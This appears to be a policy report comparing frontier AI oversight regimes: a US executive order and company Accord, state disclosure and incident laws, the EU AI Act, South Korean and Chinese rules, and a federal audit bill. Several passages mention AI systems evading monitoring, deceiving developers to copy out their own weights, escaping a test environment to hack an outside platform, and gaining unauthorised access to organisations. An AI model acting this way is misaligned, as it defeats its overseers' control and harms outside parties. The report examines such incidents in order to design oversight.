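Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The listed commitments don't include publishing the findings or sending them to the government. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, and the public might learn nothing more.

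California could penalize a company for breaking any Accord commitments that it wrote into the safety framework SB 53 requires it to publish. The Accord provides for no penalties, and companies don't have to include its commitments in their frameworks.

### Speed against permanence

The administration has moved quickly. Officials declared the testing framework complete about two months after the order, and the deadline for hiring auditors falls 93 days after the companies signed the Accord. The Biden administration took more than ten months after its order to propose a reporting rule and never finished it. New legislation could be slower still. Most of the SAFE AI Act, one of the bills in Congress, would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. New models now appear every few months, so a rule that takes effect in two years will come too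 late for several generations of them.

Another advantage is the NSA's expertise. The agency knows about attack methods and software flaws that no private auditor can legally see, and it can compare a model's abilities with those of hostile states. Because the developer has consented, the test also avoids the sort of dispute over congressional authorisation that the 2024 reporting proposal provoked. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the June order, and BGR called the voluntary framework a workable starting point.

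These advantages depend on cooperation, and the approach is weakest where a company and the government disagree. A company that breaks the Accord faces no fine. A company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model cannot see the threshold, and the order states that it creates no right enforceable in court. A company might have other legal arguments against a binding export-control directive, but if it had agreed to an informal request, it would have no formal decision to challenge. Customers and competitors are worse off, because officials who help choose the first users of a powerful model can give those users a commercial advantage without explaining why.

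It is also unclear which official is responsible for dealing with the companies. As of early August the White House had not put one person in charge, and Yicai named the national cyber director, the Treasury secretary and the commerce secretary as joint leads. The Accord has since added a task force under a fourth official. None of them had a published duty to answer developers' complaints. In their letter, the senators called for clear, transparent rules instead of shifting ad hoc instructions, and asked the administration to work with Congress on a law.

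Some of the companies that praised the order also want a law. OpenAI favours a single national standard from Congress that would replace state rules. Anthropic supports compulsory testing and giving the government power to block dangerous models. One reason for a company to prefer legislation is that the next president could revoke this order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's. The Accord is more fragile, because any of the six companies could abandon it at any time.

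### AI systems used to build AI systems

Review before release also misses models that a company uses only internally. The June order counts its 30 days back from the date a developer plans to share a model with partners, and an internal model has no such date. That model may still be writing code and running experiments for its successor. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that firms disclose how they use AI to build new models.

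Such a disclosure would help reviewers plan. If AI systems take over more of the research, capabilities could rise faster than the government expects, and the company's own staff might understand less of what they are building. The confidential summaries that California receives about internal use give only a partial view, because a company could judge the catastrophic risk to be low without describing how much of its research the models do. The SAFE AI Act would go well beyond disclosure by providing for government testing before internal use and a power to require human oversight.

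Deciding what to disclose is difficult. The share of code that AI writes is easy to count but not very informative, since a company might report 90% while its researchers still chose every experiment and checked every result. It would be more useful to know which decisions the models make without human review, how much computing power they can use without approval, and whether they work on the safeguards meant to control them. Those details would also interest competitors. Companies could file them confidentially, but the public would then have to rely on whatever the government chose to pass on.

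## The case for public disclosure and incident reports in state law

The White House keeps its framework for testing models secret, and companies can leave the Accord at any time. California, New York and Illinois have instead passed laws that require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to notify a state office of the most serious incidents. Developers still do not need anyone's permission to release a model. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the other two laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

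### Why start with disclosure

A legislature that writes a particular safety test into law has to guess what models will be able to do when the law takes effect, and can easily be wrong. In the year after California passed SB 53, models exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank. Those risks had been hypothetical until then. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a rule made too early may lock in a safeguard that does not work, while waiting leaves people exposed. Compulsory disclosure lets a state act before it has enough evidence to choose a safeguard, because disclosure provides some of that evidence.

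John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, reached a similar view in October 2026 in *Regulating the Frontier*, which compares the three state laws. Bailey called mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can, and valued how these laws hold developers to their safety commitments.

Before any state required AI companies to publish a safety framework, 20 leading companies promised to do so in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, but nobody could fine a company for breaking its promise. California's SB 53 made a company's framework enforceable. The state's legislators also found that some developers were reporting less than others, and too little to protect the public. A legal requirement helps the more careful companies because their rivals can no longer save money or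 avoid embarrassment by publishing nothing.

Incident reports are meant to warn officials in time to act. The developer usually learns of an incident first because it has the logs. If one company finds that its model has learned to evade monitoring, other companies may be training models with the same fault, and an office that receives reports from all of them might notice the pattern. State offices would also need to share reports with each other. Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

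Support for this approach extends beyond safety campaigners. Three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored SB 53, according to a California Legislature analysis. Anthropic published its own proposal for a disclosure law while states were debating theirs. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation", the Daily Herald reported.

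### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Before SB 53, California considered a much stricter bill. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, introduced in 2024, would have put duties on developers, companies that rent out computing power, and auditors. According to the law firm ZwillGen, developers would have had to follow safety procedures before training began, hire an outside auditor every year, report incidents within 72 hours, and keep the ability to shut a model down completely. The bill tied penalties to the cost of the computing power. Even at 1% of that cost, the fine on a $1 billion training run would be $10 million, ten times the maximum for a violation of SB 53.

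The bill's shutdown duty, or "kill switch", was among its most controversial parts, and the industry strongly opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and commissioned a group of experts to advise on a replacement. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, emphasised transparency and testing by independent experts.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of that advice, but the final version did not require outside testing. In July 2025, legislators added a requirement that developers hire an independent evaluator, then removed it before the final vote, according to CSIS. Developers must instead disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, and a company that involved none can report that. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025 and described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's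 *California's SB 53*.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, after dropping an audit requirement that had met fierce opposition, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. An amending bill, S. 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), then replaced the act's main provisions with text modelled closely on SB 53. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes Illinois as the third state to use the template, though Illinois brought back a compulsory annual audit.

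CSIS concludes that the strictest state proposals failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. This supports disclosure as a political strategy, because a modest law achieves more than a stricter bill that a governor vetoes. It is weaker evidence that disclosure is enough, since companies may accept a duty partly because it changes little about what they do.

### What the three laws require

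Like California and New York, Illinois sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations and for a large frontier developer at $500 million in annual revenue. A frontier developer of any size must publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also write a safety framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments and tell the state about risks from models they use internally.

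The table compares SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but safety framework from 1 January 2028 |
| Receiving office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports also go to the attorney general |
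| Safety framework | How the company "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | As in California |
| Transparency report | At or before release | At or before release | At or before release, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency agrees to |
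| Ordinary incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff who work on safety risks | None in the act | Staff who work on safety risks, and any employee who discloses a violation |
| Ownership filing | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Every year from 2028 |
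| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the framework duties in New York and California identical. Both laws cover the same ten subjects, but New York's requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, which is more demanding than California's wording. A court could find that a vague paragraph satisfies California's law but not New York's.

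The subjects of a company's framework include how the company applies safeguards after a worrying test result, how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, and what it would do in an emergency. They also include the risk that a model used in-house will get around its overseers. The company must review the framework every year.

The basic transparency report requires little beyond what would appear in an ordinary product announcement. It gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, plus a website and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. It can put all this in a system card, the technical document that developers often publish with a new model. It may redact trade secrets and security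 details if it explains the redactions as far as it safely can and keeps the unredacted version for five years.

The public will not see the incident reports or the summaries about internal use, because all three states exempt both from their public records laws. The state offices must instead produce yearly reports with anonymised information about incidents. California's begin in 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

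Illinois has adopted New York's rule that a large developer must file ownership details before it operates a frontier model in the state. A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years, while a publicly traded company lists only those who own at least 50%. Each developer must also name three people whom officials can contact, which might be the most useful information in the filing during an emergency. Developers share the scheme's running costs, and the office publishes a list of those that have filed.

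The attorney general of each state enforces the main duties in court. All three states, including Illinois, allow penalties for violating those duties only against large frontier developers. A start-up that raised billions from investors but earned less than $500 million last year would have to report an incident but would face no penalty under these laws for failing to do so.

New York's law is the easiest to update. Its office can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, such as requiring more information after an incident. California's Office of Emergency Services has no such general power. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's main definitions, but the Legislature would have to make any changes. New York's design is therefore better for people who favour disclosure because the technology moves quickly.

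### If thieves steal a model's weights

Suppose that in January 2027 a developer operating in California, New York and Illinois discovers that intruders have copied the weights of its newest frontier model. It may not have to report the theft to any of the three states, because their laws count a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Even if the stolen model were very good at finding flaws in hospital software, these laws would let the developer wait to see whether anyone got hurt.

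Now suppose the developer also learns that morning that the thieves have used the model to disable a hospital's systems, and that a patient has died as a result. The deadlines would be:

- 9 a.m. on Tuesday 12 January in all three states, if the incident poses an imminent risk of more deaths or serious injuries;
- 9 a.m. on Thursday 14 January for the ordinary report in New York and Illinois;
- Tuesday 26 January for the ordinary report in California.

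The 24-hour alert goes to whichever authority suits the danger, such as the police, and that might not be the office that takes ordinary reports. California and New York make the ordinary deadline "subject to" the 24-hour rule, which leaves some doubt about whether an alert replaces the ordinary report, so a cautious company would send both.

The ordinary report needs the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. All three states' forms also include a question about whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A company that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

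If the patient died three weeks later and the developer learned of the death on 1 February, the New York and Illinois reports would be due on 4 February and the California report on 16 February. California's emergency office could then first hear of the theft 36 days after the company did.

When the reporting period starts also matters if a company is unsure whether an incident has occurred. Illinois starts the 72 hours when a developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that one has. California starts its 15 days when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that suspected the link to the hospital on Monday and confirmed it on Friday could argue that the period began on Friday. New York's law refers to both a reasonable belief and a "determination" without stating which one starts the period, and a company might try to use the later of the two.

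The 24-hour rule also has a gap, because it applies to critical safety incidents that pose an imminent danger, but a theft does not become a critical safety incident until it has injured or killed someone. Read literally, none of these laws requires a company to warn anyone that thieves are about to use its stolen model in a first attack. Most companies would surely call the police anyway, but a reporting law should not rely on them to do so voluntarily.

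The answer could change if the model had used deception to get around the developer's monitoring and copy out its own weights, because deception of that kind can count as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt. A company's own framework might also create a duty to report. If a large developer commits in its framework to telling the authorities about any theft of weights, the state can penalise the developer for failing to do so.

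### Employees who report problems

An employee may be able to tell officials about a theft that the company does not have to report. SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who guards model weights would probably qualify. The engineer could go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they had reasonable cause to believe either that the company had broken the law or that its activities posed a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

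The company may not punish the employee for the disclosure or use a contract to prevent it. An employee who sues over a dismissal has to show that the disclosure contributed to it, but not that it was the only reason. The company then has to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Courts can order temporary relief while the case continues and can award legal fees to an employee who wins.

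Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The person who raised the concern gets an update every month. Officers and directors see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except for any officer or director accused in the report, which makes it harder for the board to claim it did not know. But "covered employee" is a narrow category, and a researcher who spots a problem outside their own job may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also does not list journalists among the people a covered employee may safely speak to.

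Illinois has similar rules, and it also amended its general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation against an employee who discloses a violation of SB 315 in good faith. The employee does not have to work on safety, and the amendment does not limit whom the employee may tell.

New York moved in the other direction. The original RAISE Act banned retaliation against employees who reported serious risks to the company or the attorney general, according to the National Law Review, but the amended act has no whistleblower section, so employees there must use the state's general law. This is a weakness in a system built on self-reporting, because outsiders often can't tell when a company's framework is misleading.

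### Companies that write their own standards

The main objection to these laws is that each company writes the standard it has to meet. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague alignment. It called the law "foundational but limited" and asked whether a disclosure-centred regime can adequately address catastrophic risk.

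Because California can seek a penalty from a company that breaks the promises in its framework, the company's lawyers have a reason to recommend vague ones. Suppose one company promises not to release a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen until outside testers have confirmed that the safeguards work, while another promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards". Both then release equally dangerous models without any outside testing. California can seek a penalty from the first company, but it would struggle to show that the second had broken its promise.

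A company can also weaken its framework. It has 30 days to publish a material change and its justification, so it could apparently change its rules, release a model under the new ones and publish the change afterwards. It would still have to summarise its risk assessment when it released the model.

Supporters reply that the companies have much of the expertise needed to design safeguards. *Trust but Verify* takes its title from this division of labour, in which companies choose their methods and publish the evidence, and government checks their claims. If legislators imposed a detailed standard today, they would probably have to borrow it from the companies, and it would be harder to change once it was law. The list of ten subjects at least prevents a company from ignoring an awkward one, such as internal use. Customers, journalists and legislators can also see vague answers and compare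 them with better ones. Over time, the best frameworks could supply the minimum standards that these laws lack.

All three statutes preserve duties and remedies under other laws, so companies also face some legal pressure from those laws. Someone injured by a model could still try to sue the company for negligence and might use its framework as evidence of what it knew about the danger.

This is a good defence of letting companies choose their tests and safeguards, at least while experts disagree about which ones work. It is less convincing about verification. SB 53 relies more on trusting companies than on checking what they do. The Office of Emergency Services can review reports and the attorney general can sue, but the law gives neither of them a specific power to inspect a company's systems or order a test.

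Scientific uncertainty does not justify the narrow definition of an incident either. Legislators do not need years of evidence to decide that officials should know when criminals have a frontier model. New York's original act listed theft and unauthorised access to model weights among its safety incidents, even if no one was hurt. A broad rule could flood a small office with reports of trivial access violations, but legislators could address this by limiting the duty to confirmed thefts. A report about an ongoing theft is itself sensitive, but the reports are already confidential. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft released in Congress in 2026, would not require actual harm for an incident to be reportable, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. However, it would allow 15 days for the ordinary report, as California does, and leave out cases in which a model deceives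 its developer.

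## Reporting and filing duties in the European Union, South Korea and China

The European Union's AI Act makes the theft of a model's weights reportable, while the American state laws do so only if someone gets hurt. South Korea's AI Basic Act has a higher compute threshold and much smaller fines than the EU's act. China's rules are instead meant to check what a public chatbot will say before it launches.

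To compare the three, suppose a developer plans a model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, and wants to offer it as a public chatbot in all three places. The rule of thumb for training compute gives:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25

That is less than a third of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois.

### Notice to the European Commission

The AI Act has two tiers of duties. The lower tier covers general-purpose AI models, which the European Commission's guidelines identify by training compute above 10^23 operations and an ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. The upper tier covers models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model belongs in this tier if it has "high impact capabilities", and training compute above 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that it does. The Commission can also designate a smaller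 model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

The example model's training compute is three times the upper threshold. Article 52 gives its developer two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will. Companies allocate chips well before a large training run, so under the guidelines they should estimate the compute before the run begins. If this developer settles its training plan on 1 March 2027, it must notify the Commission by 15 March, even if training starts in May. Under the quarterly schedule that BIS proposed in 2024, a company could have started training before reporting it.

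The notice itself is short. It gives the estimate to two significant figures, here 3.0 × 10^25, and explains how the developer reached it.

The developer may argue, and might have a good case, that its model doesn't belong in the upper tier. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise over time. A model of this size could be well behind the leaders by 2027. The developer would have to supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores, and the Commission would consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold. It would not accept the argument that safeguards make the model harmless, because it considers that a model with safeguards still has risks that need ongoing management.

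The duties apply while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

### Documents, tests and incidents

Developers in both tiers must write technical documentation and provide it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, this documentation covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use. Developers must give separate documentation to companies that build products on the model. They must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers based outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

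Some open models are exempt from the documentation duties, but those with systemic risk are not, so the developer in the example could not avoid the duties by publishing its weights. By contrast, the White House framework reportedly exempts open models from its review.

Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, including by adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay"; and protect both the models and the hardware they run on. It does not require developers to wait for permission before release.

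The guidelines interpret "serious incident" to include major cybersecurity breaches, such as a person or the model itself copying out the model's weights. The EU's code of practice allows five days for a first report of such a breach. The company in the earlier example discovered a theft on 11 January 2027. If it had signed the code, it would have to tell the AI Office by 16 January, even if no one was hurt.

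The duties can also pass to a company that modifies someone else's model, but only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that means more than 10^25 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

### Who signed the code of practice

Article 55 requires tests "reflecting the state of the art" without describing them. Independent experts drafted the code of practice to fill in such details, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The final version has 40 measures on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *EU AI Code of Practice* (2025). The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

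If a developer signs the code of practice, the AI Office mainly checks whether it follows the code, and the Commission may take this into account when it sets a fine. A company that does not sign must explain its own measures, for instance by comparing them with the code's and explaining any gaps. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing says that it may also face more requests for information and for access to its models.

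Signing the code doesn't guarantee that a company is complying. Only a harmonised standard, a formal European technical standard, would create a legal presumption of compliance. The code is a stopgap until such standards exist.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the full code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. TechInformed had earlier counted more than 25 signatories, none of them Chinese, so some may have since withdrawn, as the code allows. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest of the code for "overreach".

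Meta refused to sign the code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU’s AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Act binds Meta whether or not it signs, but Meta can show compliance in another way and so avoid any measures that go beyond the Act. The code is still less voluntary than it looks, because companies that refuse to sign may face extra requests and model evaluations.

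The signatures show that most leading Western developers thought they could accept the safety chapter. They are weaker evidence that companies carry it out. The AI Office promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. The Commission says most relevant developers are implementing the code, but it is a regulator describing its own programme.

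There is also little evidence that the EU rules delay releases. In his complaint, Kaplan predicts harm to Europe but does not identify a model that Meta held back, and there seems to be no well-documented case of a frontier model being released late because of these duties. The Act has no waiting period, so any delay would come from the time a company needs for testing and paperwork, or from its caution about how the Commission might interpret the law. A company's claim that regulation caused a delay would be hard to check without its internal schedule.

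### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission can now demand information and access to a model, in addition to ordering fixes or a recall and imposing fines. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a regulation in force since 10 August sets out the procedure, including how developers must provide access and how the Commission chooses independent experts. The Commission still prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and use its formal powers if those fail.

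The AI Office has used the mildest of these powers, the formal request for information. It sent its first requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. He writes that recipients with systemic-risk models got extra questions on Article 55. The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said it had left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

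*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that have received requests. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment that summer and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, which the Office judged insufficient. Both had signed the code, which suggests that signing does not by itself ensure that the regulator gets what it needs.

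European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission does not appear to have ordered a recall or fined anyone under these rules so far.

Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the two incidents, because they happened during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". On a literal reading, a developer could run a dangerous experiment with an unreleased model and have no obligations to the AI Office under Article 55.

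The Commission has reasonable grounds for applying the law before a model's release. Article 55 refers to risks that may stem from a model's development, and Article 52 can require notice before training has finished, which would be odd if the law did not apply until release. The guidelines also treat everything from the start of the main training run, including later versions by the same developer, as one model. This reading is strongest for a test of a model already on sale in Europe and much weaker for a test of one the developer has never released there. Because the guidelines are not binding, only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

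The AI Office also has limited staff. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, 40 people there work on AI safety. That may be enough to question a few developers, but independently testing every new frontier model would take much more work.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, amended the Act. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as certain uses in sensitive fields, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It left the 10^25 threshold and the two-week notice unchanged. It also strengthened the AI Office, which now has sole responsibility for overseeing products that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital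 Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

### South Korea's higher threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to "high-performance AI", which the enforcement decree defines as AI trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Like the EU, South Korea counts cumulative compute, so later training could bring a model above the threshold.

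At 3 × 10^25, the example model falls outside these duties, which would apply only if its developer used more than three times the compute. The developer would still have to meet the Act's transparency rules for generative AI. Separate rules on human oversight and documentation would apply if a company used the model for "high-impact" purposes in a sensitive field. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that a model can fall under both sets of rules.

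A developer above the threshold must have measures to protect users and a plan for managing risks throughout the model's life. It reports to the Ministry of Science and ICT on how it has carried them out. This is more like a compliance report than like the EU's notice, in which a developer tells officials that a model is coming.

The maximum fine under South Korea's AI Framework Act is 30 million won, or about $20,000, according to Chambers and Partners' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act*. California can seek $1 million for one violation, though even that is small for a company with a frontier model. The Korean ministry's orders to suspend or correct a violation probably matter more than the fine for ignoring them.

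For now, the ministry is mostly not imposing fines. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reported that the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves. But it promised to generally defer investigations and fines for at least a year. This grace period lasts until at least January 2027, and officials have said they may extend it. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, describes an exception for serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations.

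Before the law took effect, *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, called compute thresholds a blunt tool and objected to "process-heavy reporting" in place of oversight based on performance. A report on whether a company carried out its plan could indeed reveal little about whether the model is safe. But ITIF was predicting the law's effects, and a year with almost no investigations can't show whether it was right, or whether South Korea can enforce the duties it has enacted.

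### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and filing for public services with "public opinion attributes" or "social mobilisation capabilities", meaning that they could influence opinion or help people organise. This includes ordinary public chatbots, regardless of how much compute was used to train their models.

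The developer of the example model would have to file twice. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, explain that the algorithm filing goes to the central Cyberspace Administration of China and the generative AI filing to its provincial office. A chatbot built on a model with a thousandth of the compute would face the same procedure, while a model used only in-house would need no filing.

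TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024, explains what the assessment tests. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. The developer checks samples of its training data and then questions the model. The minimum results are:

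- at least 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000 sampled test questions;
- at least 285 refusals out of 300 questions that the model should refuse;
- no more than 15 refusals out of 300 questions that it should answer.

The third test stops a developer from passing with a chatbot that refuses every sensitive question. A national standard replaced the document in November 2025 and kept its general approach.

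Once the service is live, the provider must display the model's name and filing number. Another company that builds an app on the filed model registers with a local office instead of repeating the national filing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*.

Filing works much like approval before release, because a provider must complete it before offering the service to the public. It is very different from a review of catastrophic risk, since a model that is excellent at breaking into hospital networks could pass the tests, while a harmless one could fail because of its answers about politics. The assessment also comes too late to deal with theft during training or with a model that escapes its developer's control before launch.

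The number of filed services has grown quickly. The figures below come from the Cyberspace Administration, as reported by Cui (2025) in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert.

| Date | Generative AI services filed |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 |
| August 2024 | 188 |
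| December 2024 | 302 |
| December 2025 | 748 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 |

Local offices had registered another 481 apps and functions by the last of these dates.

These totals show that officials can process hundreds of services before launch, at least when the test is a fixed set of questions about content. Examining whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon takes scarcer expertise, so the Chinese totals are weak evidence of how fast a government could do that. They also include only the services that passed. Without the number of rejected or abandoned applications, or the time each application took, outsiders cannot tell how often services fail or how long filing delays them.

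## The case for certification by independent auditors

Chinese providers test their own chatbots with the required questions and file the results. An American bill, the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, would also have let developers judge their own systems. Senators John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it in November 2023. The Commerce Department would have written testing standards for "critical-impact" systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure, and developers would have certified that their systems met the standards. The bill lapsed without a vote in the full Senate.

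Self-certification works well for products that an inspector can easily check later, such as a toaster, which anyone can buy and test. But most of the evidence about a frontier model's dangers is inside the company, including logs, unfiltered versions of the model and unfavorable test results, so an official who doubts a certificate has little to check it against.

An outside audit takes that judgement away from the company. The main audit bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would have auditors check whether a developer follows its own safety framework and whether the framework is adequate.

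### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would have required every large frontier developer to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the director of CAISI, to audit it twice a year. The auditor would have checked whether the developer was obeying the law and had adequate safeguards. The disclosure and audit sections would have expired after three years. Members of both parties supported the draft, but the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours of its release.

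Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of the draft as H.R. 9925, with two cosponsors from each party (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has no expiry date, moves the licensing of auditors from CAISI to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and adds an emergency power to suspend a model. It also divides developers into three tiers, each with all the duties of the tier below.

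| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | Published safety framework; registration; annual compliance audit; quarterly risk summaries on internal use |
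| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years | Continuous assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

The spending test covers some companies that face lighter requirements under the state laws. A start-up that spent $2 billion on AI and earned $100 million over three years would be a large developer under this bill, but not in California, New York or Illinois. However, a laboratory that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier and not need an auditor. The bill's sponsors wanted to limit the number of companies covered. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said in an announcement from Jay Obernolte's office that the bill focused on "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models.

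Large developers would register each year with the Under Secretary, who would publish a list of those that had filed. They would disclose the same ownership details that New York requires, but the fine for operating without filing would be $10,000 a day instead of New York's $1,000.

The bill defines an incident more broadly than the state laws do. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts even if nobody is hurt, and so does losing control of a model. The company in the earlier example would have to report the theft of its weights within 72 hours, without waiting to see whether a patient died. If an incident puts lives in imminent danger, the company must alert law enforcement within 24 hours.

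By early December Trahan had released a revised version. Hashim and colleagues report that it still relies on licensed verifiers and lets the government block dangerous models, but no longer overrides stronger state laws. That change removes one of the main objections to the July bill. The revision also sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, the Republican who led the July bill, is not formally a sponsor of the new version, although Trahan says they are still talking.

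### One assessment, step by step

The July bill describes the assessment of a very large developer in enough detail to follow from start to finish. If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027, the Under Secretary would have until 30 June to write the licensing rules. If the first verifier able to take a client received its licence on 1 October, the largest developers would have until 1 October 2028 to hire one. Verifiers must report at least every six months, so the first report might not arrive until spring 2029.

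The verifier first asks for access to unredacted documents, records, systems and staff. The developer must grant it, and may impose only security rules narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. If the developer withholds anything, the verifier must describe the limitation in its report.

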